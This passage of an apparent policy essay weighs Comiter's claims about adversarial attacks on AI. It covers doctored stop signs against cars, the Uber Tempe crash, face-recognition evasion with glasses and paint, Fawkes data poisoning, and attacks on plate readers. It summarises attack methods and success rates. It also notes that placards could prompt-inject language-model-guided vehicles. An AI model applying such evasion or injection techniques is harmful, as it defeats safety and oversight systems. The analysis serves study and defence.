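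Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model, 28 failed in every run. The other two succeeded in all three runs. Both involved stop signs and the same car. One used Eykholt's method, so the attack Comiter cited works on a car people can buy. But the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the three methods.

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position. They did so even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attacker hiding a stop sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. It should therefore be easier to make a car see a sign that isn't there than to hide a real one, which is the attack Comiter imagined.

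Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the doctored stop signs had memory.

The tests also measured only whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, who could still see it through the windscreen. Comiter's scenario requires a car in which nobody is paying attention. Even then, someone who wants to cause collisions at a junction could take the stop sign down, which would endanger human drivers too. Tape has the advantage that people may mistake it for vandalism and ignore it. Comiter therefore wants police officers to learn that graffiti on a sign may be an attack.

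Cars and drones guided by language models could be open to a simpler attack that needs legible words but no computed pattern, because such models can read. If the UK National Cyber Security Centre's argument about prompt injection also applies to camera images, the model would have no reliable way to tell a genuine road instruction from one that an attacker has written on a placard.

### The crash in Tempe

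In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Comiter writes that the AI system "failed to detect a human in the road". He says the failure looked exactly like one caused by an attack, though he does not claim that anyone attacked the car, and he calls it a "terrifying harbinger" of what deliberate attackers could do.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings three months after Comiter's report. According to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her kept changing between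 vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time it changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before acting. By then, the car could not avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set, and the software was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

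Comiter was therefore wrong about detection, though he could not have read these findings. His comparison has some merit, since an unusual sight did produce wrong labels and an attacker might try to do the same. But the wrong labels were dangerous because of how the rest of the system used them. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues note that Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and that this would have prevented the collision. Combining several sensors is one of their main defences against AI attacks, but they conclude from the crash that a simple majority vote would not be safe in military systems, because an unusual case can confuse more than one sensor at once.

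### Shared data and shared models

Shared military datasets carry the same risk as the monocultures Comiter saw forming among companies, because one successful attack can work on many systems. He grants that a single supplier can afford better protection than many small ones. He recommends keeping data for critical systems unshared by default and recording which systems depend on which data, so that operators know at once which systems a breach affects.

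The Pentagon has moved towards sharing more data, which Comiter would have called a security risk. It was already planning shared data and reusable tools when he wrote. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the services to open up their separate data stores and gave them 30 days to submit catalogues of what they held. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," Hegseth said. The order also covers intelligence data.

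The RAND experiments give Hegseth some support, because secrecy made only a modest difference to input attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the training data among three separate models, so that a military could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each model was weaker, with 10–12% accuracy under attack compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. They still advise the military to protect its training data, and they did not test poisoning. Poisoning is the stronger argument for Comiter's caution, since corrupted data do more harm when more programmes use them. Lopez also reports that Hegseth planned to put leading commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, on networks throughout the department, which would then also depend on these few shared systems.

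Comiter thought cars were safer in this respect because manufacturers were building their own systems. Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support that view. The patterns that fooled one car failed on another, but only two of the four cars tested recognised stop signs at all, so this is a single comparison. Cars of the same model presumably run much the same software, so a sign that fools one would probably fool the rest. Each manufacturer's fleet is therefore a monoculture, and an attacker can buy one of its cars to practise on. A shared system also lets the manufacturer correct a known weakness across the fleet with one update. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the maker of the car they had fooled.

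## Police tools and the people they watch

Comiter twice mentions glasses with a coloured pattern on the frames in his account of the vulnerable areas. They help a criminal get past a police camera in his pages on law enforcement, and hide a member of a persecuted minority from the state in those on civil society. A camera can't distinguish between these two wearers, so anything that makes the glasses work better or worse affects both.

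### Small forces and finished products

Comiter writes in the Belfer Center report that American police were turning to AI because they had more pictures and video than officers could look through. Some departments were trying out an Amazon system that compared faces with a database of mugshots. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, was funding software to work out from a recording how many guns there were, which one fired each shot, and the class and calibre of each. Face recognition was also spreading to airport screening.

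Comiter expected criminals to attack these systems as they became common. He compares fooling a face matcher to cutting or dyeing one's hair, and he imagines a "smart silencer" that would make one gun sound like another to the software. The silencer is speculative, but researchers had already built and tested the glasses.

Comiter thinks the police are easier targets than the military, partly because of how they buy AI systems. Most forces are too small to specify an AI system, let alone build one, and he doubts that their many suppliers can handle attacks on AI, since private companies have failed to fix even well-known and easily fixed flaws. A single police force has too little buying power to demand better security from its suppliers, as the military can. He also thinks that the poor security of police computers makes it much easier to steal or corrupt training data. He suggests that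 the Department of Homeland Security might coordinate purchasing and security standards.

These arguments don't fit together very well. If a police force buys a finished face matcher, the supplier has already trained it, probably on data the force never held. Someone who broke into the force's computers would find the mugshots and could cause false matches by swapping them, but might learn little about the model. The supplier's design may be more useful to an attacker. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face-recognition systems, found that knowing the neural network's design helps black-box attacks much more than knowing its training data.

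A patchwork of suppliers also has the advantage of avoiding a monoculture. Police forces seem able to lose this advantage while still buying off the shelf, as they have with number-plate readers. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that campaigns against the readers, counts more than 6,000 American cities that use them. One supplier, Flock, controls cameras in thousands of jurisdictions, according to *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'* (Chapados, 2026). Comiter was right that forces would buy finished products, but in this market a monoculture now looks like the bigger danger. His remedy, joint purchasing, could increase that danger unless the buyers deliberately chose several suppliers.

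### What the glasses did

For his police example, Comiter cites *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues. They computed patterns for eyeglass frames, printed them for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them to real frames. The frames took up about 6% of the image the system examined. The researchers had full knowledge of the two neural networks they attacked, having trained one to recognise ten people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression.

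The researchers tested dodging, in which the wearer only wants the system to name someone else, and impersonation, in which the wearer wants it to name a particular person. Dodging worked in 80–100% of the images, although one researcher needed larger frames against one of the networks because the ordinary ones always failed. He was the only person in that network's training photographs who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. Impersonation worked in 16% to 100% of the images. When the researchers accepted only confident matches, as an operator might, two of the six impersonations failed completely.

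They also attacked Face++, a commercial system that they could query but not inspect. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, after between 25 and 134 queries on average. They altered digital photographs for this attack and did not try it with printed glasses.

Comiter makes a larger claim in his civil-society example, that researchers have shown such glasses to be "universally successful" at degrading the best face-recognition systems. His source, *Adversarial Generative Nets* by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), uses "universal" in a narrower sense. The earlier glasses had to suit one wearer, while a universal set is a handful of designs that work for many people, including people whose photographs the designers did not use. The researchers computed designs from photographs of 100 people and tested them on the other people the two networks could recognise. With ten pairs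 to choose from, 92% of those other people could dodge one network and 94% could dodge the other.

The researchers counted a person as a success if any of the ten pairs of glasses worked, and they had picked the ten that did best on the test photographs. Someone in the street would have to guess which pair to wear. These tests also used software to add the glasses to photographs.

Each pair of printed glasses the researchers wore was made for one wearer and one network. The glasses fooled that network in 96.5% of video frames on average, but they rarely fooled a network of a different type. Of the frames that fooled the first type, 7–18% also fooled the second, and none of the frames that fooled the second also fooled the first. People under surveillance seldom have a copy of the police's software, so these low figures are closer to their situation than the 92% and 94%. Comiter's phrase "universally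 successful" is therefore wrong for glasses used against an unknown system.

Sharif and colleagues told the US Transportation Security Administration about their results and suggested that passengers remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition. That would deal with much of Comiter's airport example, but it would not help with street cameras, where nobody is present to ask people to remove these items.

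### Deceiving plate readers and breaking into them

Comiter's police examples do not include number-plate readers, which have since become a major target of protest in the United States. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the time and place, and AI software extracts each car's details. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Read 20 Billion License Plates A Month* (2026) reports that they read 20 billion plates a month and that some cities are turning against them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants state laws to end mass surveillance with the readers (Schwartz and Alajaji, *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, 2026).

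*Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes people's own attempts to avoid the cameras, ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. The patterns resemble what Comiter predicted, with ordinary people using AI tools to attack an AI system. The attempts show that people have a motive, but not how often the patterns work. A barrier needs no AI and would also stop a human witness from reading the plate, so it is little evidence of a weakness specific to machine learning.

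Some cars in Britain carry "ghost plates", number plates made to escape detection by police cameras. Richman (2026) reports in *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* that the UK has been trying out AI cameras that can spot them, with seemingly good results so far. These cameras make evasion riskier, because a plate that hides a car from one camera can draw attention to it on another.

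The law may also deter people. A sticker that fools police AI cameras could put a driver in jail in Florida, according to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025). But Chapados reports that a proposed evasion system called Scarecrow is supposed to work without breaking any laws. Much may depend on whether a court treats a plate as obscured when people can read it but software can't. Drivers are in a weaker position than pedestrians because the law requires them to display a readable plate.

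In September 2026, hackers copied the data from a stolen Flock plate reader and found its encryption key, according to Constantin (2026) in *Why just destroy them*. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* that a former Secret Service cybercrime expert thought the hackers had not compromised Flock's wider cloud network. Tsui (2026) writes in *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* that some experts say hacking one of the cameras takes as little as 30 seconds.

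This was ordinary hacking, because the hackers got information out of a camera but did not make the AI misread a plate. It still supports Comiter's low opinion of police suppliers' security, and it could help someone prepare an AI attack. If the stolen camera held the plate-reading model, the hackers could practise attacks on it, as an enemy could with a captured drone, and a camera on a roadside pole is much easier to capture. The camera may not have held the model, though, because the Institute for Justice says a server uses AI to extract data about each car.

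### A kidnapper and a Uighur

Comiter includes civil society on his list because, as he writes in the Belfer Center report, "not all AI 'attacks' are 'bad'". His example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese government detains Uighur Muslims for "re-education" and uses face recognition to track their movements. The patterned glasses endanger the public when a kidnapper wears them at a petrol station to avoid the police, but they protect religious freedom when a Uighur wears them to avoid government officials. Comiter therefore calls AI attacks "dual use" and says that American policy may need to treat the same attack differently depending on who uses it and why.

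Comiter compares the use of AI attacks for protection to Tor, a network that conceals which websites a person visits, and to VPNs, which send a person's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer. Dissidents and terrorists can both use such tools. He wants human rights organisations to teach people about the benefits of AI attacks, and government agencies to teach them about the dangers.

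The comparison with a VPN is morally reasonable but weaker in practice. A person can check whether a VPN is working before relying on it, but someone wearing patterned glasses can't see what result the police system returned, and officers at a checkpoint can order the glasses off. Evading recognition this way can also endanger someone else, because the system may identify the wearer as another person. In their 2016 paper, Sharif and colleagues recognised that people seeking privacy might not want to shift blame onto others, so they also tried to stop software from detecting a face at all. They succeeded with 19 of 20 digital photographs, but some needed changes that would attract attention, and they did not test the method on real faces.

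A recent experiment with face paint gives a better idea of what protesters could expect. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for patterns that would work on anyone's face and against systems the wearer knows nothing about. They painted 20 people, took 1,120 photographs, and tested ten recognition models. Without paint, the models correctly matched photographs of the same person 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern reduced this to 95% and the best computed pattern to 80%. In computer-generated pictures, the same computed pattern reduced it to 26%.

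The results varied widely between models. One older model fell to 49%, while all three models built on transformers, a newer type of neural network, stayed above 90%. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which made the test harder for the paint than a dim street would be. Several participants couldn't unlock their phones with painted faces, and the researchers expect the paint to work better when a system has to search a very large database. Still, a protester who passes several cameras gives the police several chances at a match.

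Borsukiewicz and colleagues see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, but they say that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. A kidnapper could also just wear a mask, and phishing gangs prefer old tricks to computed attacks for much the same reason. So the paint is most useful to someone who can't cover up, for instance because the law forbids masks. The project is itself dual use. The researchers had protests in mind but also mention military camouflage, and the Luxembourg Army paid for the work.

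### Photographs already collected

People can also try to protect themselves before a camera records them, by altering the photographs they post online. A free program called Fawkes makes changes that are hard to see. If a company trains a face-recognition model on the altered photographs, the model should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person later. This is a poisoning attack in Comiter's terms. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

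Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering photographs can't protect people from facial recognition for long. Once a company has copied a photograph, the person can no longer change it, so the alteration has to defeat every future model the company uses for as long as the face stays recognisable.

They tested the argument on photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the protected user. Against an ordinary model, Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran other people's photographs through the tools and trained the model on the results. The model trained this way made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else.

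A company could also simply wait. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against a model published the following March. LowKey failed against a general-purpose image model, released the same month as LowKey, that the researchers adapted to faces. Updating the software did not protect people who had used the old version. When half of a user's photographs had the old protection and half the new, the error rate was only 6%. A single unaltered photograph online could also greatly weaken the protection.

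The experiment used tidy collections of photographs and only one protected user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice, but the argument about timing does not depend on those details. That argument also raises a problem for Comiter's advice to human rights groups. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that people who trust the protection may post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. They also trained a detector that recognised altered photographs almost perfectly, and note that police might single out anyone who uses such protection.

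They don't extend the argument to glasses and other disguises. There, the operator has to choose a defence first, and the wearer can then change the disguise. This helps only if the wearer finds out that the old disguise has stopped working. If the police keep their video, they can also run a better model on it later, which puts the wearer in the same position as someone with old photographs online.

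A newer method's protection has held up better when images are altered. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional models of faces, which people use as avatars. The researchers put the protected images of 60 people through 49 changes that might remove the protection, including compression, blurring and AI face restoration. Even when they used a version that gives up some protection for a more natural look, a face-recognition system matched only 4.83% of people on average, and 15% after the change that weakened the protection most. These tests don't show whether the protection would survive a retrained system or a better one developed later, so they don't resolve the problem Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised.

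### Whether to publish a defence

In his Belfer Center report, Comiter warns that publishing a good defence against AI attacks, if researchers ever find one, would protect American companies and institutions but also help oppressive governments defeat attacks that dissidents had come to rely on. He describes this as the reverse of the usual debate about software flaws. Ordinary flaws are largely unknown when an agency such as the US National Security Agency finds them, but they are usually easy to repair. The agency must decide whether to reveal the flaw so that others can repair it or keep it secret and exploit it. The weakness that AI attacks exploit is already widely known but has no known repair, so the decision is whether to reveal a repair once someone finds it. Comiter does not settle the question, but he wants countries to realise that publication will have effects beyond their borders.

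Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, share Comiter's concern that defences can help suppress dissent. They imagine a state using face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing, and the state responds with a toolkit of defences released by the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters put on the patterned glasses from the 2016 experiment, the state stops using face recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

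This scenario is hypothetical, but it raises a risk that Comiter leaves out of his Xinjiang example. Even a successful attack may lead the state to adopt more intrusive surveillance. Albert and colleagues also describe attacks that protect people in ways other than hiding them. Some can reveal whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which might help someone sue the company that used it. Others might expose a lending model that takes race into account. A defence that blocks these techniques makes it harder to hold companies to account, in democracies too.

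Comiter's dilemma assumes that a defence is a separate discovery that somebody could keep secret, but the experiments make that doubtful. The transformer models resisted the face paint without special training, and Fawkes failed against a model whose developers had not set out to defeat it. If ordinary progress in face recognition weakens these protections, withholding a defence would give dissidents little extra time. Baidu's toolkit also shows that useful defences can come from outside the United States. The dilemma would be more serious for a defence that worked against every kind of input attack, but nobody has such a defence.

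Albert and colleagues want companies that supply defences to refuse customers with poor human rights records, and not to help anyone harden a system against protesters. This is more practical than keeping research secret, because installing and maintaining a defence takes expertise that a supplier can refuse to provide. They concede that voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing commercial spyware, and a state with its own suppliers can ignore a foreign company's refusal.

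Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, because technical protection won't last. Americans who object to plate readers can also seek legislation, and Constantin reports that lawmakers unveiled a bill called the No FLOCK Act in September 2026. Seeking legislation is little help to a Uighur in Xinjiang, where the government that would have to pass the law also runs the cameras.
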